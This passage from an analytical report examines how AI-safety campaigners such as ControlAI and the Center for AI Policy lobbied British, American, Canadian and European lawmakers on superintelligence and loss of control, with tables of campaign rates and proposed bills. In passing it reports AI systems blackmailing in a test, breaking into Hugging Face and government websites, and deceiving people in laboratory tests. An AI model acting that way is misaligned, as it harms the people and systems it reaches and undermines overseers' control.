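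The authors are not neutral. They belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff founded, and ControlAI commented on their draft. They disclose this, ask for criticism, and publish their figures, so readers can redo the calculations.

By their account, the closest match is Zero Hour, a small organisation that has been gathering support for a climate and nature bill since 2020. ControlAI gained 125 supporters in 16 months, or about 7.8 a month, while Zero Hour gained 246 in about five and a half years, or 3.7 a month. But ControlAI had about three people working on Parliament, and Zero Hour only one or two. If Zero Hour had 1.5, the two organisations gained supporters at nearly the same rate per person, about 2.6 a month for ControlAI and 2.5 for Zero Hour. If Zero Hour had only one, its rate per person was higher than ControlAI's, at 3.7 a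 month.

| Campaign | Politicians signed | Months | Signed per month | MPs only, per month | Parliamentary staff | Signed per staff-month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 | 7.8 | about 2.9 | about 3 | 2.6 |
| Zero Hour | 246 | 66 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 1–2 | 1.9–3.7 |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 12 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 3–5 | 1.5–2.4 |
| Big Ask | 412 | 42 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 10–20 | 0.5–1.0 |

The comparison also depends on who is counted. Only about 46 of ControlAI's supporters were MPs, and peers risk less by signing because they don't face election. ControlAI and Zero Hour gained MPs' support at the same rate, while the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on the European Union, gained it more than twice as fast.

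The other campaigns had advantages that ControlAI lacked. Before the People's Pledge began, a YouGov poll had found 61% of the public in favour of a referendum, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days. The Big Ask had some 200,000 people writing to their MPs, and it only needed those MPs to sign an early day motion, a kind of parliamentary petition that a member can sign with almost no effort or risk. When ControlAI started, the American congressman Ted Lieu was reportedly the only sitting legislator who had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI. For a small group with an unfamiliar and rather alarming message, 125 names is a good result.

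Speed is still a weak measure of success. The most willing people tend to sign first, so early figures make a campaign look faster than it is, and ControlAI's figures cover only its early months while Zero Hour's cover years. Campaigns can also lose supporters at elections. The Conservative Environment Network spent 15 years building a caucus that peaked at more than 130 MPs and had 49 after the 2024 election. ControlAI should be better protected because it has supporters in several parties.

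What those MPs did next matters more. The government included the Big Ask's climate bill in its programme 18 months after the campaign's launch, and the bill became law in 2008. ControlAI's 46 or so MPs made up about 7% of the Commons, which is enough to start a debate but not to pass anything that ministers oppose.

### Whom ministers were meeting

Ministers met with the AI industry far more often than with ControlAI. lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its allies in official disclosures for the last quarter of 2024 and all of 2025. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI, held 314 of them, or about five a week. It held almost nine times as many meetings on AI with industry as with everyone else. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings with the department, while all the non-industry groups together had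 28. ControlAI had about one recorded meeting with a minister across all departments, and none with a minister from this department.

The paper acknowledges that the comparison is uneven, because ControlAI was mainly trying to meet backbenchers. Companies also don't necessarily use their meetings to oppose safety rules. In 2023 the heads of the three leading labs discussed existential threats with Sunak at Downing Street. The count gives a good idea of who attended meetings, but little idea of what companies asked for. British governments control most of Parliament's time and draft nearly all the bills that pass, so ControlAI's supporters in Parliament could press for a law but could not get one passed on their own.

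### Two debates in the House of Lords

The first formal act in Parliament, thirteen months into the campaign, was a debate of just under an hour on 8 January 2026, which the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax of Cameron had secured (Hansard, 2026). He thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech, and asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international agreement to prohibit it.

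Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, claims that the group's work "led to" this debate and the one that followed. Fairfax's speech supports a smaller claim, that ControlAI helped him argue for a view he already held. He had worried about intelligent machines since his twenties, and had spoken about them in the Lords two years earlier, before ControlAI sent its first email to a parliamentarian. He took the wording of his question from the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence service, who had warned of AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control".

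There is better evidence that ControlAI persuaded some of the other speakers. Lady Ritchie of Downpatrick, a Labour peer, said she understood from "helpful briefings by ControlAI policy advisers" that nobody had a technical solution in sight. Lady Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, explained that modern AI systems are grown rather than built piece by piece. Lord Goldsmith, a former Conservative minister, quoted the extinction statement and then Amodei's remark about understanding 3%. García Martínez had recommended these lines as memorable eight months earlier. They also circulate outside ControlAI, so any one speaker may have found them elsewhere, but it would be odd if all of them had.

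Several peers raised other concerns. Lady Kidron spoke about Britain's dependence on American suppliers such as Palantir, and Lady Bennett, who was sceptical about human-level AI, spoke about a power cut in Berlin. Lord Leong, speaking for the government, pointed to the AI Security Institute, which had by then tested more than 30 models, and to a fund of up to £15 million for research on keeping AI controllable. He personally thought it would be very difficult to cover everything in one AI bill.

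Three weeks later, on 29 January, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked what plans the government had to propose an international moratorium on superintelligence. He too thanked ControlAI. According to Hansard (2026), ten members spoke before the minister and were about evenly divided on the idea. Lord Strasburger called a moratorium with binding international regulation "our only hope", and the Bishop of Hereford thought it was the only safe way forward. Lady Neville-Jones thought a moratorium was highly desirable but impossible while Donald Trump was president. Lord Tarassenko considered it unenforceable. Lord Markham, speaking for the Conservatives, feared that a one-sided moratorium would let North Korea or al-Qaeda develop superintelligence first.

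Most of the doubters accepted the warning, and peers agreed more about the danger than about ControlAI's remedy. Markham said that everyone understood the danger of AI pursuing objectives different from ours, and he wanted heavy investment in checking whether models were aligned and whether engineers could build kill switches into them. Tarassenko wanted the government to consider a law requiring companies to open their models to the AI Security Institute, whose tests depend on the companies' consent. Lady Lloyd, the minister, replied that she could not speculate on further legislation.

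The subject came up again on 3 February. Lady Berger asked when the government expected superintelligence to arrive (Hansard, 2026). She did not mention ControlAI in her question, which may be a sign that the subject had begun to spread without the group's help.

### An off switch for data centres

ControlAI's supporters also tried to change the law. On 18 March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled an amendment, new clause 12 (NC12), to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. He had drafted the amendment with ControlAI's input, and eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and the Welsh nationalist party Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it. Computer Weekly called it a "kill switch".

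The full text is in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Under NC12, regulations could give the secretary of state the power to order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system in one, in an emergency. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- something had compromised an important computer network;
- an AI system running in a data centre had caused this or contributed to it;
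- the result was likely to be catastrophic, meaning large-scale disruption of essential services, serious damage to national security or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

Data centre operators would have to install whatever equipment they needed to obey such an order, and hold regular drills. Failing to do so would be a criminal offence. The minister would have to explain any shutdown to Parliament within seven days.

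NC12 was only partly about misalignment. A hacker using an AI tool could meet its conditions as easily as an AI system acting on its own. Superintelligence appears near the end, in a duty to report every six months on possible causes of an emergency, including AI systems that could "escape human oversight". This breadth may have been good tactics, since a member who thought superintelligence was fiction could still want an off switch for cyberattacks.

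In May, lgonza wrote that NC12's sponsors had made Parliament consider binding powers against catastrophic AI risk for the first time by tabling the clause, but added in the same sentence that the House had not yet considered it. MPs reached it on 16 June, in a single debate on more than 40 new clauses and amendments, and Sobel spoke in that debate. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists the three amendments that went to a vote, which concerned digital sovereignty, hostile states and sharing data with countries that lack fair trials. The House rejected all three. NC12 never reached a vote, and the Commons passed the bill the same day.

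Parliamentarians kept raising the gap that Sobel had pointed to. *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn* (Howse, 2026) reported that they complained in July of an "AI-shaped hole" in the bill. In August, UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) included an amendment from Lady Kidron to find out whether the bill covered chatbots. By early September, peers were again asking for emergency shutdown powers, according to *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026).

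The government then tabled its own amendment on 19 October, which would help it learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes what seems to be the same clause and says it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products.

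If the clause passes, it will be a binding rule, the fifth rung of the ladder, in the bill that ControlAI's allies had tried to amend. Most of the credit probably belongs elsewhere. The clause deals with inspection and incidents, while NC12 dealt with shutdown, and the government tabled the clause after several weeks of reports that AI agents had attacked official websites abroad. But ControlAI and Sobel did ask for AI powers in this bill seven months earlier, when hardly anyone was interested.

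### A bill to ban superintelligence

Sobel went further on 8 September, when he introduced a bill to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence. ControlAI wrote the bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. Its first purpose, as listed in ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, is to effectively prevent such systems within the United Kingdom. It would also create powers to monitor and restrict AI development. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) discusses it alongside a similar bill in the United States.

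The bill is the outcome of the British campaign most clearly attributable to ControlAI, since its text would not exist without the group. It was also one of the easier formal acts to obtain. Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) points out that bills without government backing usually have little chance of passing, and that members often propose them to draw attention to an issue.

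Three days later ControlAI published a letter from more than 70 MPs and peers to Andy Burnham, the new prime minister. Stan (2026), in *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*, reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers and Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service. They asked Burnham to support Sobel's bill and to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement.

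The letter's call for a ban and a treaty went much further than the statement that ControlAI's supporters had been signing since 2025, which called for regulation. At least some people signed both, including the Labour MP John McDonnell. If at least two-thirds of the letter's signatories came from the 93 Westminster members who had signed the statement by May, then a majority of those members were willing to support the stronger demands. Signing the letter is better evidence of conviction than signing the statement, which a member might have done to be agreeable at the end of a pleasant meeting.

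The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said at the Labour Party conference that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He argued that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

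Neither argument is strong. John Buyers, a lawyer whom Breese consulted, said that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer who pays for licences may train a model on the material, and one who trains without them risks a lawsuit from the owners, which is different from a prohibition. The government is itself working to remove the obstacle of energy and data centres. Leong had told the Lords in January that the government's AI growth zones would unlock gigawatts of capacity by 2030.

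Burnham did take up something close to the letter's other request. He told the conference that he would put AI "centre stage" at the G20 and develop a global code covering its benefits and risks. A code is much weaker than a treaty against superintelligence, and that month's news had given him plenty of other reasons to talk about AI. Even so, he had made a public commitment on AI within weeks of the letter, and ControlAI had not had one from any previous prime minister.

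The Commons scheduled the second reading of Sobel's bill, its first proper debate, for Friday 13 November. Bills of this kind wait at the back of a long queue on such Fridays, and if time runs out, a single MP can block one by calling "object". The Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake was due to open a debate on the risks of advanced AI on 19 November. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described it as the first in the Commons chamber on regulating such systems, so MPs very probably did not debate Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence six days earlier.

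Lake planned to ask for binding rules on the most powerful systems, restrictions on "runaway machine intelligence" and British leadership of an international effort through the G20. These requests are close to ControlAI's own. Beforehand, he cited two recent examples, AI agents that had broken into government systems and an engineer who had left Anthropic with a warning that superintelligence could threaten human existence within the decade. In early 2025 ControlAI's advisers had needed a list of famous names to get a member to listen, but by late 2026 an MP could make much the same case by citing recent news.

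### Canada and Germany

ControlAI has since taken the method abroad. It works in Washington and has one staff member each in Canada and Germany. Andrea reports that the total number of legislators briefed in Canada and Germany rose from about 50 to more than 100 in the first months of 2026. By May the Canadian adviser alone had met 100 in about nine months, according to lgonza. The advisers could show each new legislator a list of others who had already signed, an advantage their British colleagues had lacked.

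After ControlAI's meetings in Canada, parliament held a series of hearings on AI risk and superintelligence, which ControlAI says its work brought about. A hearing is a formal act, and the hearings came sooner than the first debate had in Britain. Andrea and a colleague testified, as did Malo Bourgon of MIRI, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, and the AI researcher David Krueger. The presence of so many campaigners makes it more believable that ControlAI contributed to the hearings. It also means that the committee heard a good deal from one side, at least judging by the witnesses ControlAI names. The group has started a Canadian campaign for a ban on superintelligence. It reports meetings in Germany but no hearings or bills, which puts its work there on the lowest rung, attention.

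## Lobbying the United States Congress

ControlAI began briefing members of the US Congress in mid-2025, but senators had heard a blunter version of the warning a year and a half earlier. On 6 December 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three colleagues from both parties held a closed forum called "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". The participants' written statements are public, and the advice in two of them differs widely.

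### Two statements to the Senate

Malo Bourgon (2023), the chief executive of MIRI, argued that developers would probably soon build systems that surpass people at most cognitive tasks. When researchers automate a task such as chess, the machine usually passes the human level quickly and keeps improving. He expected the same to happen with science, persuasion and planning how to gain power. He argued that developers could not ensure that such systems would have goals that match people's, because they train them without understanding how they work. MIRI had spent over a decade on that problem and thought humanity was nowhere near solving it. If someone built smarter-than-human AI before it was solved, he thought the most likely outcome was human extinction. He said the systems of 2023 posed no such threat.

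Bourgon asked for a federal office with the power to license frontier AI development. Until it existed, he wanted companies to be required to test their models for dangerous capabilities and report the results to the new AI safety institute in the Department of Commerce, which could halt development in an emergency. He noted that President Biden's recent executive order required developers to report the results of their tests but might not require them to run any, which would give companies an incentive not to test. He also wanted a registry of advanced AI chips and, eventually, an international coalition whose members would not build smarter-than-human AI until scientists agreed that it was safe.

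Hodan Omaar (2023), an analyst at the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), told senators to be wary of this kind of language. Her example was "God-like AI", a phrase from Ian Hogarth's newspaper article that April. She wrote that critics had accused scientists of playing God before, and that some people had feared the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. It did not, and she argued that halting the research would have been a mistake.

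The comparison with the collider is weak, because physicists could dismiss the black hole by pointing out that cosmic rays have struck the Earth for billions of years with more energy than the collider produces, without destroying it. There is no such record for machines cleverer than people. But Bourgon's case had a gap too. He relied mostly on MIRI's own judgement and a few quotations from Hinton to get from "we do not understand these systems" to extinction as the most likely result, so a senator who didn't already trust MIRI or Hinton had little to check.

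The two were closer on what to do, since both wanted somebody to check what new models could do, though Omaar would have let companies choose whether to take part. Omaar accepted that policymakers could not know which experts were right, and proposed an institute modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. It would devise tests for AI of human-level generality and alert the world if anyone built it.

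In May 2024 the four senators published a policy roadmap in which they called for at least $32 billion a year for AI research and left safety rules to the committees. The forum had brought the warning some attention, the lowest rung of the outcome ladder.

### The Center for AI Policy

Four volunteers with no political experience launched the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) in June 2023 to ask Congress openly for strong AI safety legislation. Jason Green-Lowe, who became its executive director, wrote in a 2025 appeal for funds that CAIP chose Congress because it rarely repeals its own laws. By contrast, a new president can cancel a predecessor's orders, as happened to Biden's order on AI, and the federal government can override state laws.

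CAIP published a model bill, the Responsible AI Act, in April 2024 and revised it a year later to appeal more to Republicans. Under the revised version, private auditors would have to examine the most advanced models. A small federal office would check the audits and could block a model's release if its audit was unsatisfactory. Groups of people who suffered at least $1 billion in damage from an AI disaster could sue, and developers could not escape liability by passing the blame to a customer with no money. Operators of the largest data centres would have to know who their customers were. CAIP wanted the government to be able to impose a pause in AI development, but did not ask for one.

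This was unusual at the time. Green-Lowe noted that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal had published a one-page framework in 2023 without a bill to supply the details. Mitt Romney and three other senators turned their framework into a bill, but it covered only the misuse of AI to make weapons of mass destruction, not misaligned systems.

CAIP held 406 meetings with congressional offices in under two years. Its lobbyists met with most of the aides responsible for AI policy about once a quarter, for half an hour each time. Many of these aides had never heard that AI could be catastrophic. To meet others, CAIP held panels on subjects such as AI and music, and a "demo day" on Capitol Hill in February 2025, where 14 university teams showed risky uses of AI. Representative Bill Foster attended the demo day for half an hour.

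According to Green-Lowe, three senior members' offices accepted CAIP's edits to their draft bills, such as one to give a safety office more power. None of those bills passed. He would not name the offices because that would have broken Washington etiquette, so outsiders cannot check the claim. He also mentioned Representative Tom Kean Jr., who sent AI companies a letter of sharp questions that echoed CAIP's wording. But Kean had already pledged to promote AI safety when CAIP endorsed him, so he may have needed little persuading.

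CAIP had about six full-time staff on average and held roughly three meetings per employee per month, close to ControlAI's pace in Britain. ControlAI got signatures because it asked for something a parliamentarian could do alone the same day. CAIP was asking for a law, which needs a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and a president willing to sign, so the same amount of lobbying was bound to produce fewer measurable results.

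In spring 2025 Green-Lowe announced that CAIP would have to close within 30 days unless it found new money. It found none and closed. He blamed donors who worried about AI but preferred to fund research. A former employee later estimated that less than 3% of funding for AI safety went to advocacy, and that the field had at least three governance researchers for every advocate. American tax law adds to the imbalance, because donations to a group that mainly lobbies are not tax-deductible and many foundations cannot make such donations.

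The same former employee gave CAIP's own mistakes more weight than Green-Lowe had. The group had hired too quickly, lacked technical expertise and disagreed about its direction, and two founding members left early. Some funders also feared that clumsy lobbying would make AI safety a partisan cause. CAIP may have made them more nervous by talking openly about catastrophe when most other groups in Washington used milder language.

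These explanations are compatible. A lobbying group in its second year has mostly personal contacts to show donors, whereas a research group has papers. Green-Lowe expected the aides he knew to call CAIP for advice once an alarming incident made Congress want to act. Such an incident occurred in the summer of 2026, about a year after CAIP had closed.

### Fellows on the staff

Philanthropists also reached congressional offices by funding fellowships. Congress lets outside organisations pay for temporary fellows on members' staffs, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022, places AI specialists in these posts. Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, provided much of Horizon's early money and also paid for a good deal of research on catastrophic AI risk. Fellows work in the office every day and may draft the member's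 questions or parts of a bill, whereas CAIP's lobbyists got half an hour a quarter with an aide.

Politico described the arrangement in October 2023. Critics said that a billionaire's money was turning Congress's attention towards speculative disasters and away from present harms such as bias. They added that licensing, which people worried about catastrophe often favoured, would protect the leading labs from competitors, and that Open Philanthropy had close ties to some of those labs. Horizon replied that it did not tell its fellows what to advise. Technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, also helped pay for congressional AI fellows through a scientific society.

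Lawmakers and voters have good reason to want such funding disclosed. The fellows' influence is harder to establish, because whatever they write goes out under a member's name, and offices that ask for an AI specialist are likely to be interested in AI already.

### The industry's answer

In 2024 companies opposed to strict rules began a loosely coordinated lobbying campaign. IBM and Meta led it, and the chipmaker Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch supported it. They told legislators that AI was more a business opportunity than an existential danger, and that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China.

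Some of the lawmakers being lobbied became less worried. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, had signed the extinction statement in 2023 and called himself "freaked out" by advanced AI. A year later, as co-chair of the House task force on AI, he told Politico that being scared was not enough to legislate on. "I would need to know what is the threat or the harm," he said. His Republican co-chair, Jay Obernolte, had talked with IBM and its allies for months. He called licensing "the wrong path" and said that his colleagues had become more realistic about the dangers, and that these did not include an army of evil robots. Senator Todd Young, one of the hosts of Schumer's forum, thought that people grew more comfortable with the government's existing steps as they learned more about the models.

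The lobbying may well have contributed, but Lieu's complaint was also fair, because the extinction statement was too vague to give legislators anything to put in a bill.

The contest then moved to elections. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in commitments, to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Two former congressmen, a Democrat and a Republican, set up a rival network called Public First to support candidates who want safeguards. Anthropic, itself an AI company, gave $20 million to the network's campaigning arm in February 2026.

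The Democrats won back Congress in November 2026. Both funds had supported candidates from both parties, and voters had many other concerns, so the result doesn't show which fund spent its money better. Senator Bernie Sanders said afterwards that AI had become a major campaign issue across the country, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

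### A hearing about China

Rivalry with China was one of the industry's best arguments against safety rules, but it also brought the misalignment warning back to Congress. In June 2025 the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on advanced AI. *Washington is waking up to AGI*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, records what members said there. AGI (artificial general intelligence) roughly means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

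Representative Jill Tokuda asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their AI systems, and whether a mistake by any country, including America, could produce an independent AI that everyone would have to deal with. Neal Dunn raised an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude resorted to blackmail. Raja Krishnamoorthi said he was working on a bill that would require AGI to be aligned with human values. Dusty Johnson, a Republican, suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members".

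Several of these remarks were prompted by the testimony of Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who worked for an advocacy group, the AI Policy Network. He could present loss of control as a national security issue, since an escaped Chinese system would endanger Americans too, and this suited a committee focused on China. Transformer described the mood as more durable than the alarm of spring 2023. But members who were alarmed at a hearing would not necessarily vote to restrain AI, and Transformer also noted that Congress seemed ready to bar states from regulating it for ten years.

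### ControlAI in Washington

ControlAI started its American campaign at about this time, under Connor Leahy, and adopted CAIP's plain talk about catastrophe. By its own count, it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025. Its original statement in Britain called for binding regulation, but in Washington it asks for a worldwide prohibition on superintelligence. It does not support measures that do not address the extinction risk, such as a moratorium on data centres.

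ControlAI also says it has helped citizens send over 195,000 messages to their elected officials. If all of them went to Congress, that would be about 360 for each of its 535 members. Such emails won very few signatures in Britain, so the total is a better measure of how many citizens care than of how many politicians they have persuaded. The number of briefings is also a limited measure, because it combines members with their aides and there is no count of how many acted afterwards. On these figures, ControlAI's American briefings have gained attention but have not been shown to produce public commitments, as its British ones have.

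Members' worries about AI were still scattered on 16 April 2026, when a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on the subject with company executives and academics. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) gives remarks by eight members. They asked about civil servants putting sensitive data into chatbots, fake pornography, energy use and how to attract AI firms to their districts. John McGuire feared that an AI system might refuse on moral grounds to let American forces kill. Min worried that the effects of AI would set off a revolution.

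Only Eli Crane, a Republican, put the strongest form of the warning to the panel, asking whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, the founder of ITIF, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us." He then urged the government to fund AI safety research seriously, because people needed to know much more about how the models work. ITIF had argued against alarm, and Atkinson's colleague Omaar had been as doubtful about catastrophe in 2023, but the think tank now wanted public money spent on safety research.

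Many of those present were also worried about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos, a danger that no campaigner had to explain to them. The company had released Mythos only to selected customers.

### Sanders's briefing

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In early September, the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic, warning that neither it nor OpenAI took the dangers seriously. Sanders then wrote to every senator that "Congress needs SERIOUS discussions about this issue" and invited them to a private briefing. *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (Curi, 2026) listed three speakers: Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who had investigated the Hugging Face incident.

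The briefing was due to last an hour on the afternoon of 16 September. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) noted that no one from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was on the programme. Cotra was probably the most useful choice of speaker because she could tell senators what an AI system had already done, while Hinton and Tegmark could tell them what they feared.

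The meeting took place, and *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (Cirrone, 2026) describes it as bipartisan. The press named the speakers but not the senators who came, so it is hard to judge whether the briefing changed anyone's position. Tegmark, who has campaigned on the issue for years, said that concern was finally breaking through in Washington. He had just appeared at a conference with Sanders, a socialist, and Steve Bannon, the right-wing media host and former adviser to President Trump. An alliance that broad is new, but their presence does not show what senators with politics between theirs think.

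The briefing was also poorly timed. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that day that the chance of action before the November elections had essentially gone. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, had signalled that the House would do nothing on AI before its six-week recess.

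### The Sanders-Casar bill

A week later Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. The ban covers any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports penalties of up to 20 years in prison. Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026) compares those penalties to the existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

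The bill would also pause work on the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would submit their plans to the department before development and need its approval before releasing a model to the public. The department would work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence.

A further ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics" may be the hardest part to apply. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these characteristics include a system's ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, modify its own functions and deceive humans. Models already on sale have deceived people in laboratory tests, so the ban could cover products that millions of people use unless officials interpret deception narrowly. Stix and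 colleagues warned about this sort of overreach in definitions of loss of control.

Sanders plainly has misalignment in mind. He asked whether people really wanted a superintelligence that "could act independently of human control". But the briefing did not persuade him of this view. In August he was already backing legislation to pause AI development, and he had announced the new bill before the experts came, so he was using them to reach his colleagues.

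Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking in a personal capacity, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". In January, British peers had divided in the same way over a moratorium.

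The bill's sponsors unveiled it on 23 September, before it had a number. Cappelletti thought it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, and it has not become law. After the election, Sanders was still calling on both chambers to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

### Bills closer to the centre

More cautious legislators were also negotiating a bipartisan safety bill that September. They were Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, and John Thune, the majority leader. People with knowledge of the talks said that Coxon's resignation was the main motive, according to LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes one idea that senators discussed, a "duty of care" under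 which the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. In 2023, Bourgon had proposed a duty of care that included rigorous testing, but the idea is common enough in American law that senators could easily have come to it without him.

OpenAI, the leading AI company, was now emailing congressional offices to ask for mandatory national safety rules. Even so, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said he was frustrated and that the committee could not take up a bill until after the election.

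Some of the doubters of 2024 had changed their minds again. Lieu was promoting a bill with the Republican Nathaniel Moran to require AI companies to build a human-operated "kill switch" into their systems. Two years earlier he had wanted to know what harm a law would prevent, and AI agents had since provided an example by hacking public websites. Obernolte was championing the Frontier Act, a broad AI bill, with the Democrat Lori Trahan. Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their 2025 bill and wrote that rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts". Foster, who had toured CAIP's demo day, was pushing with Lieu for a House select committee on AI with subpoena power. His support is weak evidence of CAIP's influence, because he had been a physicist before entering politics and would likely have been interested in technology without the half-hour visit.

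In early December, two more proposals joined a revised version of Trahan's bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Who would test the models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet federal safety standards |
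| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Independent organisations | A developer needs approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Independent organisations | Evaluation, without binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest on misalignment. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people. The government could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Most of the measures would take 18 months to come into force, a long delay for a technology that changes every few months, but the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once.

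Like CAIP's earlier suggestions, these proposals include outside auditors, a federal office that can stop a release, and liability for developers. CAIP's lobbyists may have helped make such ideas familiar. But the resemblance is weak evidence of CAIP's influence, because California had recently passed its own law on independent verification and Congress was reacting to a summer of incidents.

As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no binding rule on loss of control. The closest federal measure is an instruction from the White House task force on AI, which has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. The instruction does not come from a new law, and a later president could drop it. That risk was Green-Lowe's reason for lobbying Congress. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress convenes in January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to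 reintroduce it.

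## Laws in the European Union, California and New York

The European Union, California and New York have passed binding rules on loss of control, but Congress has not. These laws reach the fifth rung of the outcome ladder. The European law goes furthest because it requires companies to reduce the risk as well as disclose it.

### How general-purpose models got into the AI Act

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, regulated AI according to its use. A program that sorted job applications would face strict rules, but the draft had none for a general-purpose model that could do the same job among many others. The Future of Life Institute, which later published the pause letter, lobbied to close this gap. OpenAI lobbied against this in 2022, telling officials that its general-purpose systems were not high-risk in themselves. ChatGPT came out that November and made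 the gap much harder to defend. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to put duties on the developers of such models.

Those duties were nearly dropped again in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers should merely follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties. France and Germany each had an AI start-up to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively, and both companies had lobbied against binding rules. In December, negotiators agreed on two tiers of duties. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, but only those whose models pose "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce the dangers. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and officials can also consider other measures, such as how many people use it.

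The experts' warning influenced the Act's text. One of the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) repeats a phrase about "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" from the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding statement issued months earlier. The recital also mentions the danger of models copying themselves.

This is good evidence that the warning influenced which dangers the duties cover, but weaker evidence that it led lawmakers to create the duties, because they also had commercial reasons to do so. Without the duties, a small European firm that built a product on an American model would have carried most of the legal responsibility for a system it could not inspect.

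### The Code of Practice

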